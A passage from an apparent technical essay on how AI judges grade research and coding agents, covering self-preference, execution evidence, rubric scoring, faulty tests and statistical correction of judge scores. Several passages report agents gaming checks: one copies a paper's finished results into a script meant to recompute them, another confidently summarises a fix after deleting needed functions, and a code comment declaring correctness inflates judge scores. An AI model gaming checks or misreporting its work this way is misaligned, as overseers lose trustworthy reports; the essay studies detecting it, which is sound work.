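| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.55 | +0.16 |

The text again had more influence than the label. Self-preference also isn't universal, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 rated its own family's texts lower than predicted (middle row). A benchmark designer therefore can't correct for self-preference by subtracting a fixed amount from the score of every model in the judge's family.

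Small averages can hide large effects on individual documents. In an earlier experiment, Popov used four texts he had written and collected 152 ratings for each combination of judge, document and filename. On average, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rated the same documents 0.10 points lower under a Claude filename than under a rival's. For individual documents, the difference ranged from −0.56 to +0.75. These effects are large for this judge, whose average ratings of the four documents spanned only 1.9 points. They could also depend on how the judge receives the file. In a small follow-up with one document, a Claude filename raised the rating when the text was part of the prompt and lowered it when the judge opened an uploaded file.

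Removing model names is worthwhile even though it leaves most self-preference in place, because it is easy and removes a source of error that designers can't predict for a given submission. Removing comments and variable names too would hide more of an author's style, but it would also remove information that a judge may need.

In a research submission, model names can appear in folder names, configuration files, logs and the report. A script can replace them with a neutral word, but it should leave the rest of each filename alone. A judge that selects files by name, as PaperBench's sometimes does, might not find the code it needs if every file is renamed *document_1*, *document_2* and so on. If the experiment itself uses Claude or Gemini, the judge may have to check which model the agent ran. Names that describe the experiment should therefore stay, even if they give the judge a clue about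 who carried it out.

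## What running the code adds to a judge's verdict

A program behaves the same way whatever its files are called and whoever wrote it, so running the code protects against surface-feature bias more directly than renaming files or deleting comments. How much a grader learns from the run depends on what the grader checks afterwards. The table lists five kinds of execution evidence, from weakest to strongest.

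| Evidence | False passes it prevents | False passes that remain |
|---|---|---|
| The code parses | Code with stray brackets or broken indentation | Code that crashes when it runs |
| The program runs to the end | Code that needs a missing file or calls a function that doesn't exist | A program that skips the experiment, hides its errors or uses the wrong method |
| The log shows the required step | Experiments that never started | A message that the program prints whether or not the step worked |
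| The outputs match the expected values | Faulty methods, if the fault changes the result | Copied values, and faults that leave these outputs unchanged |
| The program passes independent tests | Faulty behaviour on the inputs that the tests cover | Faults on other inputs, and faults in the tests themselves |

A parsing check takes almost no compute and would have caught all the unparsable answers that Fetanat's judge approved, but it can't detect a script that trains the wrong model. Such a script also runs to the end and produces a convincing log, so the mistake is most likely to show up in its results.

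Even when a script's results match a paper's, the script may not have computed them. In *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (2026), an agent called Artisan writes scripts to regenerate tables from published papers. A checking program runs each script in a fresh container, an isolated software environment, and reports a static error, a runtime error, mismatched results or success. In one case, the agent found a table's finished results among the paper's files and wrote a script that used them. Such a script can pass the mechanical check, so a language-model judge reads each successful script to see whether it computes the results or copies them.

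Running the code therefore removes some false passes but not all of them. In the running example, the judge wrongly passes 12 criteria and gives a score of 30%. If the code behind five of them crashes, checking whether it runs lowers the score to 25%. The other seven still depend on the judge's reading of the code. The check has to test each criterion's own code rather than count a crash elsewhere in the script.

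### Logs from the agent and logs from a rerun

An agent's own log is weak evidence even if the agent is honest. It may come from an earlier version of the code, or from the only one of several runs that worked. The agent may also have shortened it. If the grader reruns the submission on a clean machine, as PaperBench does, the log comes from the code that the judge is grading. The rerun also shows whether the code depends on files that existed only on the agent's machine.

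The agent's code still determines what goes into the log, so rerunning Claude Fable 5's faulty completeness check in *Into the Unknown* would give the same false result. The grader's own software can record evidence that is harder to distort, such as whether the program exited with an error, how long it ran, and whether it passed tests that the agent didn't write.

Some judges look for this kind of evidence themselves. The judge in *Reimagining computational quantum research with AI scientists* (2026) traces the values in each figure back to the saved data and the code that produced them. It can catch a figure that doesn't match its data, but the data still come from the agent's own run.

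In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), the judge has a command line in the same environment as the agent and can recompute numbers. The paper argues that reading alone can't reveal some faults, such as an error in units, a leak of test data into training, or an experiment that ran on toy data. That is probably too strong, since a careful reader can sometimes see a leak in the code. But the records can exceed four million characters, and no judge reads them in full. The judge is instructed to rerun small computations if a claim looks suspicious and inspection can't settle it, so a false claim that looks plausible may never trigger a rerun.

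The judge in *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) can run Python and shell commands before it decides whether a program is correct. It can also write code that generates a counterexample, an input on which it expects the program to fail. A separate system then runs the program and a reference solution on that input. This helps guard against judges that invent faults, as those in Crupi and colleagues' study often did, because anyone can check the counterexample without trusting the judge. A verdict that the program is correct can't be proven this way, because a program that works on one input may fail on another.

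### Judging the same work with and without execution evidence

*RealClawBench* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. Its 281 tasks come from real sessions with OpenClaw, an agent that developers use to edit files and run commands. One judge received only the task, the rubric and the agent's final output. The other also received summaries of the agent's tool use, data about the run, evidence from the reconstructed task and the results of the benchmark's own checking programs. People labelled the same 281 cases as done, partly done, failed, unclear or missing.

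| Measure | Output only | With execution evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Same label as people | 31.7% | 81.5% |
| False "done" verdicts | 21.0% | 4.2% |
| Missed "done" verdicts | 64.9% | 12.3% |
| Missed rule violations | 29.7% | 11.4% |

In one of the tasks, the agent had to stop an error message from leaking access tokens. Some runs ended with a confident summary of the fix, although the agent had deleted functions that the program needed. A judge that sees only the summary cannot tell that those functions are gone.

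The judge without execution evidence was strict rather than lenient. If the two error rates for "done" are shares of the unfinished and the finished tasks, this judge had s = 0.35 and f = 0.21, while the judge with the evidence had s = 0.88 and f = 0.04. Adding the evidence would lower the expected score in the running example only from 24% to 21%. But for an agent that truly meets 60% of the criteria, it would raise the score from 29% to 54%. Without the evidence, the judge would score a weak agent about right by luck and barely distinguish it from a much better one.

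This comparison can't show how much a log helps a judge, because the better-informed judge also saw the results of the checking programs, which nearly gave it the answer. The appendix that describes the comparison also doesn't state whether both judges used the same model. A cleaner experiment would have one model grade the same research submissions with and without the log from a rerun, but nobody seems to have published one.

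Additional evidence sometimes barely changes a judge's accuracy. *ProofPatch* (2026) tested whether a judge could tell if mathematical statements in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, meant the same as their informal versions. The judge was 84.0% accurate with evidence from the proof checker in its prompt and 84.5% accurate without it. The checker can show that a statement is false or contradictory, but not that it has the intended meaning. It found such a problem in only 47 statements, and the judge had already flagged 40 of them. Letting the checker's findings override the judge's verdicts changed seven of them and improved five.

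These results are compatible because execution evidence helps most when it bears on many criteria and reveals something the judge can't see in the text. A log should therefore help more with PaperBench's execution criteria than with a criterion about whether a loss function follows an equation.

### Reading and testing in R2E-Gym

In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared a judge that reads and a grader that runs tests, then combined them. They used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects. An agent resolves an issue by writing a patch (a set of code changes) that passes the benchmark's hidden tests. Their agent made 26 attempts at each issue, and a grader then picked the best patch without seeing the hidden tests.

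The judge, which they call an execution-free verifier, was a model with 14 billion parameters that they trained on successful and failed attempts. It read the issue, the patch and the trajectory, which is the record of the agent's thoughts, its commands and their output. It then predicted YES or NO, and its score was

score = P(YES) ÷ (P(YES) + P(NO))

The execution-based verifier first ran the project's existing tests and kept the patches that did best on them. A second model explored the code and wrote new tests for the issue, and each remaining patch scored one point for every new test it passed. The table shows the share of issues resolved by the patches each method picked.

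| Method of choosing | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| Single attempt, no choice | 34.4% |
| Judge, patch only | 37.6% |
| Judge, patch and trajectory | 42.8% |
| Tests | 43.7% |
| Judge and tests combined | 51.0% |
| Perfect choice | 64.4% |

Without the trajectory, the judge lost 5.2 of the 8.4 points it had added to a single attempt. The patch alone determines whether an issue is resolved, so the team concluded that the judge relied heavily on other cues, especially the agent's thoughts. When the judge wrongly approved a patch for the mathematics library SymPy, the two passages that received the most attention inside the model were the agent's own claims, including that it had handled edge cases and that the fix worked.

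The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the drop suggests. A trajectory also contains the output of the agent's commands, which can be good evidence that a patch works. The judge reached 41.4% in another version of the experiment, where it appears to have received the trajectory without the thoughts. If so, the thoughts account for only 1.4 of the 5.2 points, and most of the rest came from the agent's actions and their output. The SymPy example still shows how a judge may accept an agent's confidence as proof.

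For most issues, fewer than 20% of the generated tests distinguished the best-ranked correct patches from the incorrect ones. Many tests didn't reproduce the bug, and many others failed even on the correct solution, usually because the tests themselves had errors. For a small share of issues, up to 10% of the tests were "toxic", meaning they passed an incorrect patch and failed a correct one.

The combined method kept only the patches that the judge scored highest, ranked them by the number of tests passed, and used the judge's score to break ties. Its resolution rate was 16.6 points higher than that of a single attempt. This is almost the sum of the 8.4 points gained with the judge and the 9.3 gained with the tests, which suggests that the judge and the tests made largely different mistakes. More than half of the improvement over the judge came from tests that the projects' developers had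 already written. With only those tests, the combined method had a resolution rate of 47.4%.

### Later judges that beat generated tests

The 51.0% was a record for openly available models at the time, but others soon passed it. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a judge that can read much longer trajectories and compared it with successors to both of R2E-Gym's verifiers. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 explore the project and write a rubric of weighted yes-or-no criteria for the issue, which GPT-5 then used to mark each patch without running it. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified issues resolved. The graders chose among 32 attempts in *SWE-RM* and 16 in *Agentic Rubrics*.

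| Study | Agent's model | Single attempt | Generated tests choose | Judge chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shum and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 51.6 | 54.6 | 62.0 |
| Shum and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-Max | 67.0 | 67.6 | 74.6 |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 22.6 | 33.6 | 40.6 |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 39.6 | 49.0 | 54.2 |

In all four rows the judge chose better than the generated tests did. This doesn't mean that reading code is better than running it, because models wrote the tests in the fourth column, while the benchmark's own tests decided which patches were correct. SWE-RM also relies heavily on execution. It was trained on trajectories that tests had labelled as successes or failures, and its input at grading time includes the output of the agent's commands. A version limited to 32,000 tokens could score only 12.5% of the trajectories and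 resolved 67.4% of issues, compared with 74.4% for a version that could read them all.

Picking the best of many attempts is also easier than scoring each attempt accurately. Shum and colleagues describe two judges that raised the share of resolved issues by similar amounts, 4.7 and 4.5 points, but differed by 0.095 in AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. When the team trained an agent with each judge's scores as rewards, one agent improved steadily and the other's training collapsed. A partial-credit benchmark reports the score of every submission, so a judge that is good at picking the best attempt may still be unsuitable for it.

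In the same study, training with both kinds of feedback worked best. An agent whose reward combined test results with the judge's score resolved 54.8% of issues in single attempts, compared with 51.8% for one that learned from tests alone. An agent trained on the judge's score alone improved faster at first but ended up weaker, probably because some of the scores it learned from were wrong.

Raghavendra and colleagues' method is closer to how research benchmarks grade. Because of R2E-Gym's findings, they withheld the trajectory from every judge. Their rubric scores had an AUC of 0.886 against the benchmark's tests. When Claude wrote the rubrics from the issue alone, without exploring the project, the resolve rate was 4.0 points lower for one agent and 1.4 points lower for the other. The method cost about 29 cents per issue for 16 attempts, compared with 52 cents for generating tests. Combining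 the rubrics with generated tests worked better than either alone, as in R2E-Gym.

### Why rubric scores and test results disagree

*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of how well such a rubric score works as a grade. It scored 7,291 patches by 15 systems on SWE-bench Verified. The researchers work for Faros AI, a software vendor, and propose the method for comparing coding agents on a company's own projects, so they may have a commercial interest in the result. They have published their rubrics and verdicts, and they report the method's failures in detail.

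Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote one rubric per issue, and GPT-5.4 marked the patches in a single call with no tools. Among patches for the same issue, the average AUC was 0.826, but for 9% of the issues the scores were no better than chance. Patches that resolved their issue averaged 84%, and patches that didn't averaged 51%. An agent that resolves 20% of issues would therefore get a partial-credit score of about 58% if its patches of each kind got these average scores.

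Some of that credit is fair, because a patch can meet most requirements and still fail one test. But 17.9% of the failing patches scored at least as high as the average successful one. Gerek and colleagues trace the disagreements they examined to several causes.

The judge can miss defects it should catch. It gave 94% to a patch for the astronomy library Astropy, even though a badly indented line stopped the code from being imported. A parsing check would have caught the error. The judge can also score identical work differently. Four patches for an issue in the web framework Django made only the same one-line change to the settings, but three scored 76% and the fourth scored 24%.

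In other cases, the tests were at fault. Another Django issue was about a crash when a user enters an out-of-range year. Nine patches handled the error the way the program already handled other invalid dates, and the judge gave all nine 100%. They failed the test because it expected the literal text "0-0-0", which does not appear in the issue. The 17.9% includes these nine patches as leniency, although the judge may well have been right.

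Tests can also miss faults that a judge finds. One patch was supposed to stop default sorting rules from affecting how Django groups database records, but it also disabled the effect of sorting rules that a user sets explicitly. The patch passed every test, but the judge correctly marked the rubric's criterion about explicit sorting as unmet. The patch's score of 8% was still too low, because the judge also failed it on things it had done properly and on details of the official solution that the issue didn't require.

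Raghavendra and colleagues tried to estimate how often a strict rubric is right. They had GPT-5 classify the rubrics' objections to patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7. It classified 54% of the objections as useful, most often because the patch had missed the root cause or an unusual case, and the other 46% as redundant, too specific or mistaken. GPT-5 had also graded the patches, so it may have overestimated the share of useful objections.

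### High scores for strong agents' failures

The most worrying result for a benchmark is that a judge reading patches could hardly tell the strongest system's failures from its successes, though it could for the weakest system. In Gerek and colleagues' data, failing patches scored on average only 6 points lower than successful ones for the strongest system, compared with 48 points lower for the weakest.

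Gerek and colleagues suggest this pattern could be useful because the scores may measure how close each failure came to success. Ranking the systems by the scores of their failing patches alone gives almost the same order as ranking them by success rate, with a correlation of 0.968. Test records partly support this interpretation. Of the strongest system's failing patches, 29.8% passed at least some of the tests they were supposed to fix, compared with 3.8% of the weakest system's. But the correlation is just as high among patches that passed none of those tests. The stronger systems' higher scores on these patches could reflect partial progress that the tests don't measure, or mistakes that look more convincing. The second explanation is at least plausible, since Zhou and colleagues found that judges miss more of a strong model's mistakes in mathematics. People would have to examine the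 failing patches to decide between the two.

If stronger agents' failures are only more convincing, running the code is most useful for judging the best agents. A judge can reject much of a weak agent's work just by reading it, but a strong agent's mistakes may show up only when someone runs the code.

### When the tests are wrong

Tests are useful for checking a judge only if the tests are correct. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently. According to Gerek and colleagues' summary, 59.4% of these tasks had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. OpenAI had selected difficult tasks, so this rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Even if all the other tasks were sound, about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks would be faulty.

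The audit distinguishes two kinds of faulty test. A narrow test requires one particular implementation. For example, one issue in the code checker Pylint is a request to show type hints in diagrams, but the tests import a helper function called *get_annotation* that the issue doesn't mention, so a correct solution without that function fails. A wide test checks for things the task didn't require. An issue in SymPy describes one missing root of an equation, but its tests also cover other problems that the official patch fixed. OpenAI published a second audit in July 2026, which also found problems with tests and task descriptions in the newer benchmark SWE-bench Pro.

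Faults like these lower an agent's success rate. Narrow tests also make judges look more lenient than they are, as the unstated function names in Fetanat's tests do, so the measured values of f are too high. The error is largest for strong agents if their remaining failures are concentrated on the faulty tasks.

The environment in which a test runs can cause errors too. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) points out that a verdict also depends on installed packages, network access, and limits on time, memory and processors. Allowing network access lets an agent download the official fix. If network access is blocked and the grader has stored only the packages that the official solution needs, a correct solution that needs a different version can't be built and gets the same verdict as a wrong one. Developers often validate a grader by confirming that the official solution passes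 and an empty one fails, but neither check would reveal this fault.

Software tests alone can't confirm a research result. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that a test establishes how a program behaves, while a paper claims a scientific result. For example, a training script may pass tests of its loss function and data loading even though the improvement it reports comes from a lucky random seed. To check the reported improvement, the grader has to rerun the experiment.

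### What it costs to rerun an experiment

Testing a SWE-bench patch takes less time than rerunning many experiments. The agents in *Into the Unknown* spent about 14 hours on each submission. Not all of that time went into experiments, but a full rerun could easily take longer than the 28 minutes the judge spent grading.

A rerun may also fail to settle the question. Training usually involves chance, so an honest result of 81.2% might come out as 80.6% the second time. The grader has to decide in advance how much difference to accept, and a wider tolerance fails less honest work but lets more false results through. Recording the random seeds helps, but according to *Autonomous Research Agents*, only 38% of the systems it surveyed release seeds and execution traces, while 83% release code.

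Auditing the code first and running only what the audit can't settle can save computing time. *Beyond the Text* (2026) describes ReAgent, a system that compares an agent-written paper with its code and then runs the code to test the paper's claims. The first stage found 82% of the projects whose code contradicted the paper. However, its F1 of 0.69 implies that about four in ten of the projects it flagged had no contradiction, so many honest projects would fail if nobody checked further. A benchmark that reran only the flagged projects would also miss the 18% of contradictory projects that the first stage didn't flag.

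Random spot checks avoid that gap. Suppose that a submission reports 20 experiments, four of them wrong in a way that a rerun would reveal. If the grader reruns three at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (16/20 × 15/19 × 14/18) = 51%

With six reruns, the chance rises to 79%. The agent must not know beforehand which experiments the grader will choose. Over many submissions, spot checks give an unbiased estimate of how many reported results fail to reproduce, with a fraction of the work of rerunning everything, though they can't correct every criterion in a single submission.

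## Scoring rules, several judges and calibration against human grades

When an experiment costs too much to rerun even as a spot check, or needs data that the grader can't get, the judge's reading of the files is the only evidence for most criteria. Benchmark designers can still restrict the marks that the judge may give, add more judges, or compare a sample of its verdicts with human grades, but only the last of these shows how far a score is from the truth.

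### Partial credit within a criterion

Suppose a criterion requires the agent to run its method on all four of a paper's datasets, and the agent runs it on three. A judge that can only answer "met" or "not met" should answer "not met". A judge with a middle grade can give half credit, but it must then decide how much work deserves half.

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, tried both kinds of marking on long reports by agents that search the web. The judge marks each of 2,593 criteria as satisfied (1), partially satisfied (0.5) or not satisfied (0). Weights run from −5 to 5, with negative weights for faults such as factual errors, and

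score = sum of weight × mark over all criteria ÷ sum of the positive weights

Nine experts also graded the reports. The team measured agreement between the judges and the experts with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each grade. Agreement was 0.53 to 0.57 when the team kept partial marks as a middle grade, and 0.72 to 0.76 when it counted them as not satisfied.

Part of that rise occurs because guessing is right more often with fewer grades. If all grades were equally common, it would score about 0.33 with three grades and 0.50 with two. With three grades, the judges scored roughly a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement, and with two they scored about halfway. The middle grade still seems to make judges less reliable, but the effect is smaller than the raw difference of about 20 points.

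It also raised the scores of all three agents by 6 to 8 points, without changing their order. Gemini Deep Research went from 61.5% to 67.7% and Perplexity's agent from 48.7% to 56.6%. The agents wrote reports, not code, so the increases may differ for a research submission.

A rubric without a middle grade can still give partial credit across criteria. The designers could replace the criterion about four datasets with four criteria, one per dataset. The agent would then earn three-quarters of the weight from yes-or-no marks, which is how PaperBench rewards partial progress.

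In Sharma and colleagues' tests, adding short examples to the criteria raised yes-or-no agreement by 1 to 3 points. Having a language model expand and rephrase the criteria lowered agreement by about 20 points, to between 0.51 and 0.56.

### Correcting the score

If people have measured a judge's true-pass rate s and false-pass rate f, we can rearrange the formula for the expected score to recover the true share of criteria met:

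p = (E − f) / (s − f)

In the running example, E is 0.30, s is 0.90 and f is 0.15. The corrected score is 0.15 / 0.75, or 20%, which is right.

The estimated true score depends heavily on f, the judge's false-pass rate. The observed 30% corresponds to a true score of 25% if f is 0.10, but 14% if f is 0.20. An error of five points in s moves the estimate only between 19% and 21%.

The correction sometimes gives an impossible score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.8% on PaperBench's execution criteria, which the rates above would correct to −18%. A clearly negative result like this means that the rates don't fit the work being graded.

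The correction can also handle a middle grade, but it needs more error rates. Two grades have two independent error rates, three have six, and six have 30. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that overused the middle of a six-grade scale. It gave 312 of 1,000 items a grade that only 250 deserved. Correction with 200 labelled items brought the average estimate down to 265, though the estimates varied more between simulations.

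### How many human labels are needed

The measured rates come from a finite sample of human labels, so the corrected score has a margin of error. Lee and colleagues use this approximation:

standard error = √[E(1 − E)/n + (1 − p)²·f(1 − f)/m₀ + p²·s(1 − s)/m₁] ÷ (s − f)

Here n is the number of criteria the judge marked, m₀ is the number of human-labelled criteria that the work failed to meet, and m₁ is the number it met. With thousands of criteria in a benchmark, the first term is tiny, so the human labels determine the precision. The square root is divided by s − f, which is small when the judge barely distinguishes good work from bad. Dividing by a small number magnifies every error in the measured rates.

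The table applies the formula to judges from earlier sections. It assumes a true score of 20%, a very large number of judged criteria, and human labels for a random sample of them.

| Judge | s − f | 95% margin with 200 labels | Labels for a margin of ±5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.75 | ±6 points | 330 |
| Typical judge of feedback on student programs | 0.21 | ±26 points | 5,500 |
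| GPT-4-turbo, Java functions | 0.22 | ±31 points | 7,600 |
| GPT-4-turbo, Python functions | 0.11 | ±61 points | 29,000 |

Peng and colleagues' annotators needed about twelve minutes per label, so 330 labels would take about 66 hours. For the weaker judges, the correction is practically useless.

Lee and colleagues give a more encouraging example, in which about 200 labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide in total. The observed score and f are both 0.30, so the corrected score is zero. The interval can't extend below zero, which removes about half its width.

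These calculations also assume that the labels are independent. A judge's errors within one submission tend to cluster, so ten labels from the same submission provide less information than ten from different ones. If the errors have a correlation of 0.25, the ten labels provide about as much information as three independent ones. A benchmark should therefore spread its labels over many submissions.

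### Whether to use the judge at all

If people have to label 330 of an agent's criteria anyway, they could ignore the judge and report the share they marked as met. In the running example, that would take only about 250 labels to reach a margin of ±5 points. The correction uses its labels to measure the judge's accuracy, and this judge isn't accurate enough for that to reduce the number of labels needed.

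Lee and colleagues worked out when a judge's corrected score is more precise than human labels alone. If the judge's two error rates are equal, both must be below about 15%, and even then the corrected score is more precise only for agents with true scores in the middle of the range. With error rates of 10%, that means true scores between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

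A method called PPI++ combines both sources. It starts from the human pass rate and adjusts it with the judge's verdicts:

estimate = human pass rate on the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on all criteria − judge's pass rate on the sample)

If the judge passes more criteria overall than in the sample, the sample was probably harder than average, and the estimate goes up. The method sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a poor judge gets a λ near zero and has little effect on the estimate. In the running example, λ is about 0.57 and 200 human labels give a margin of ±4 points. Without the judge, the same precision would require about 350 labels.

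PPI++ needs labels for each new agent. The correction formula can in principle reuse old labels, because it needs them only to estimate the judge's rates, s and f. Lee and colleagues show that the formula remains accurate when a new agent meets a different share of the criteria, as long as s and f stay the same.

### When the rates don't carry over

Fiedler tested this reuse on exam answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The raw verdicts had reversed the two models' ranking in biology. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

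| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| Correction, with Qwen's rates for both models | −33.0 | −8.9 |
| Correction, with each model's own rates | −0.2 | −3.7 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | −0.9 |

Correcting the scores with the judge's rates from another model made the comparison worse than making no correction. In biology, the judge, Mistral Large, passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. The correction assumed 99% for both, so the correct answers that the judge rejected made Gemma look weaker than it was. Using each model's own rates gave an estimated difference close to zero, but with a 95% interval from −64 to +53. The PPI++ estimate had the right direction but overstated the lead threefold.

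The mathematics results show that a simple check can mislead. The difference between the two models' values of s − f could have been due to chance, so the borrowed rates looked acceptable, but the correction still gave Qwen a clear lead when the two models were practically tied.

Surface features can cause the same problem within a single agent's work. In Moon and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 2.0 Flash had s = 0.80 and f = 0.37 on Python programs without comments. Suppose a benchmark uses those rates to correct the score of an agent that declares its code correct in a comment. If the agent meets 20% of the criteria, the raw score is 56% and the corrected score is 46%. The comment adds 11 points to the raw score but 26 to the corrected one, because dividing by s − f enlarges any bias that the measured rates don't include.

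Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting each group and then combining the results. This would help with a known bias, but each group needs its own labels, and researchers can't group responses by a feature they haven't thought of.

Rates may also change between fields. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) studied a related kind of calibration, in which a judge gives the probability that an answer is correct. An adjustment fitted on labelled answers from one field makes these probabilities more accurate in that field. Afrin and Shihab applied adjustments fitted in one field to another, using eight fields that included mathematics, summarisation and code generation. Platt scaling, a common two-parameter adjustment, made the probabilities less accurate in 34% of 448 transfers. Temperature scaling,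 which has one parameter, did so in 9% when fitted on just 16 labels from the new field.

Much of that improvement comes from using the simpler method, temperature scaling, which did harm in only 13% of cases even without labels from the new field. But new labels also helped Platt scaling, reducing the share of cases in which it did harm from 34% to 12%. These percentages are rough, because most of the judges were small models and each field had only 40 questions. They also apply to probabilities, so they can't be used to estimate how often a corrected rubric score would be wrong.

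Afrin and Shihab also tested whether an adjustment will transfer between fields if answers are correct about equally often in both. The difference in answer accuracy was a poor predictor of the harm done by transferring the adjustment. The correlation was 0.25 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's, and either could be due to chance. The judge's measured error on the 16 labels from the new field was a more reliable predictor. This suggests labelling at least a small sample whenever a research benchmark adds a field or a new kind of agent.

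### Testing a judge with altered text

Some problems can be found without a full set of human grades. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) present a tool from the research organisation RAND that makes altered copies of responses and checks whether a judge's verdict changes when it should. They tested four judges with it on small samples from several benchmarks. FORTRESS and HarmBench concern harmful requests and have yes-or-no verdicts, while PERSUADE has student essays scored from 1 to 6. The table shows how often the judges gave the expected verdict, averaged over the four.

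| Change to the text | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, same text again | 83% | 68% | 38% |
| Spacing or indentation (three tests) | 73–83% | 50–62% | 35–53% |
| Paraphrase | 58% | 72% | 60% |
| Longer version | 65% | 77% | 43% |
| Rewritten to deserve the opposite verdict | 50% | 63% | Not tested |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes disrupt judges more than wording changes do. The first row casts doubt on this for the essays, because the judges were just as unreliable when nothing had changed. In FORTRESS, paraphrasing disrupted the judges more than layout changes did. Only HarmBench gives the conclusion some support, and that result could be chance because each benchmark had only about ten original responses.

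A fourth test is closer to research grading. The tool edited 16 records of agents' work so that they broke a rule, and another 16 so that they complied. Claude Opus 4.5 missed five of the 16 violations, which gives f = 0.31, while GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick each missed two. Gemini 2.5 Pro also missed two but wrongly rejected four of the compliant records. Sixteen cases are too few to rank the judges, since five misses out of 16 could come from a true miss rate of 15% or 50%.

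The tool can't yet replace human work. People had to correct 14 of the 16 records with violations, mainly because the model that wrote them had safety restrictions. The tool's layout and length tests would still be a cheap first check on a code judge before anyone pays for labels.

### Why more judges don't cancel shared errors

The best panel of three judges in the agent test had exactly the same error rates as GPT-4o alone. A panel helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ,

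effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would produce fewer than one such item on average. At that correlation, adding more similar judges could not raise the equivalent above about 2.6 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges are equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

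A benchmark that takes the majority verdict of five judges, each with f = 0.15, would pass about 3% of unmet criteria if the judges' errors were independent. If the errors had a correlation of 0.39 and followed the beta-binomial model described earlier, it would pass about 12%, hardly better than the 15% for a single judge.

Errors that judges share also make their agreement look more convincing than it is. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, treating ten judges' votes as independent understated the variance of their average by a factor of 2.85, so a correct confidence interval would be about 1.7 times as wide as one that assumes independence.

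Several judges are still useful because at least one must be wrong on any criterion where they disagree. Benchmark designers could have people grade those criteria first. They would also need human grades for a random sample, because the disputed criteria exclude all the errors that the judges share, and rates measured on them alone would be misleading.

### What a benchmark should publish

A reader needs both s (the share of met criteria that the judge passes) and f (the share of unmet criteria that it passes), with their margins of error, for each type of criterion. Suppose a judge has s = 0.90 for both code and execution criteria, but f = 0.30 on code and 0.05 on execution. If the labelled sample contains 40 unmet code criteria and 60 unmet execution criteria, the pooled f is 0.15. An agent that meets 40% of the code criteria would score 54% on them, but correcting that score with the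 pooled f gives 52%.

The rates depend on the whole grading procedure, so the report should also give the judge's exact version, its prompt and the rules that decide which files it sees. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* treats the handling of unreadable verdicts as part of a judge's reliability. Silently counting them as passes or failures changes s and f. If the developers replace the judge, they can run the new one on the criteria that people have already labelled. Publishing the labels with the submissions lets others do the same without repeating the labelling.

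The report should state how many criteria people labelled, how those criteria were chosen, which agents' submissions they came from and how often the annotators agreed. Fiedler recommends saying whether a score is raw or corrected, whether the same rates are used for all agents, and which sources of random variation the confidence interval covers. In the running example, a benchmark might report a raw score of 30% and a corrected score of 20% (95% confidence interval 14% to 26%), based on 200 labels from that agent's own submissions.

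A report that compares agents should also give each agent's score. On law questions, Mistral Large gave Gemma 72% and Qwen 70%, when their true scores were 33% and 31%. It overrated both by 39 points, so a report that gave only the two-point gap would have made a very lenient judge look accurate.
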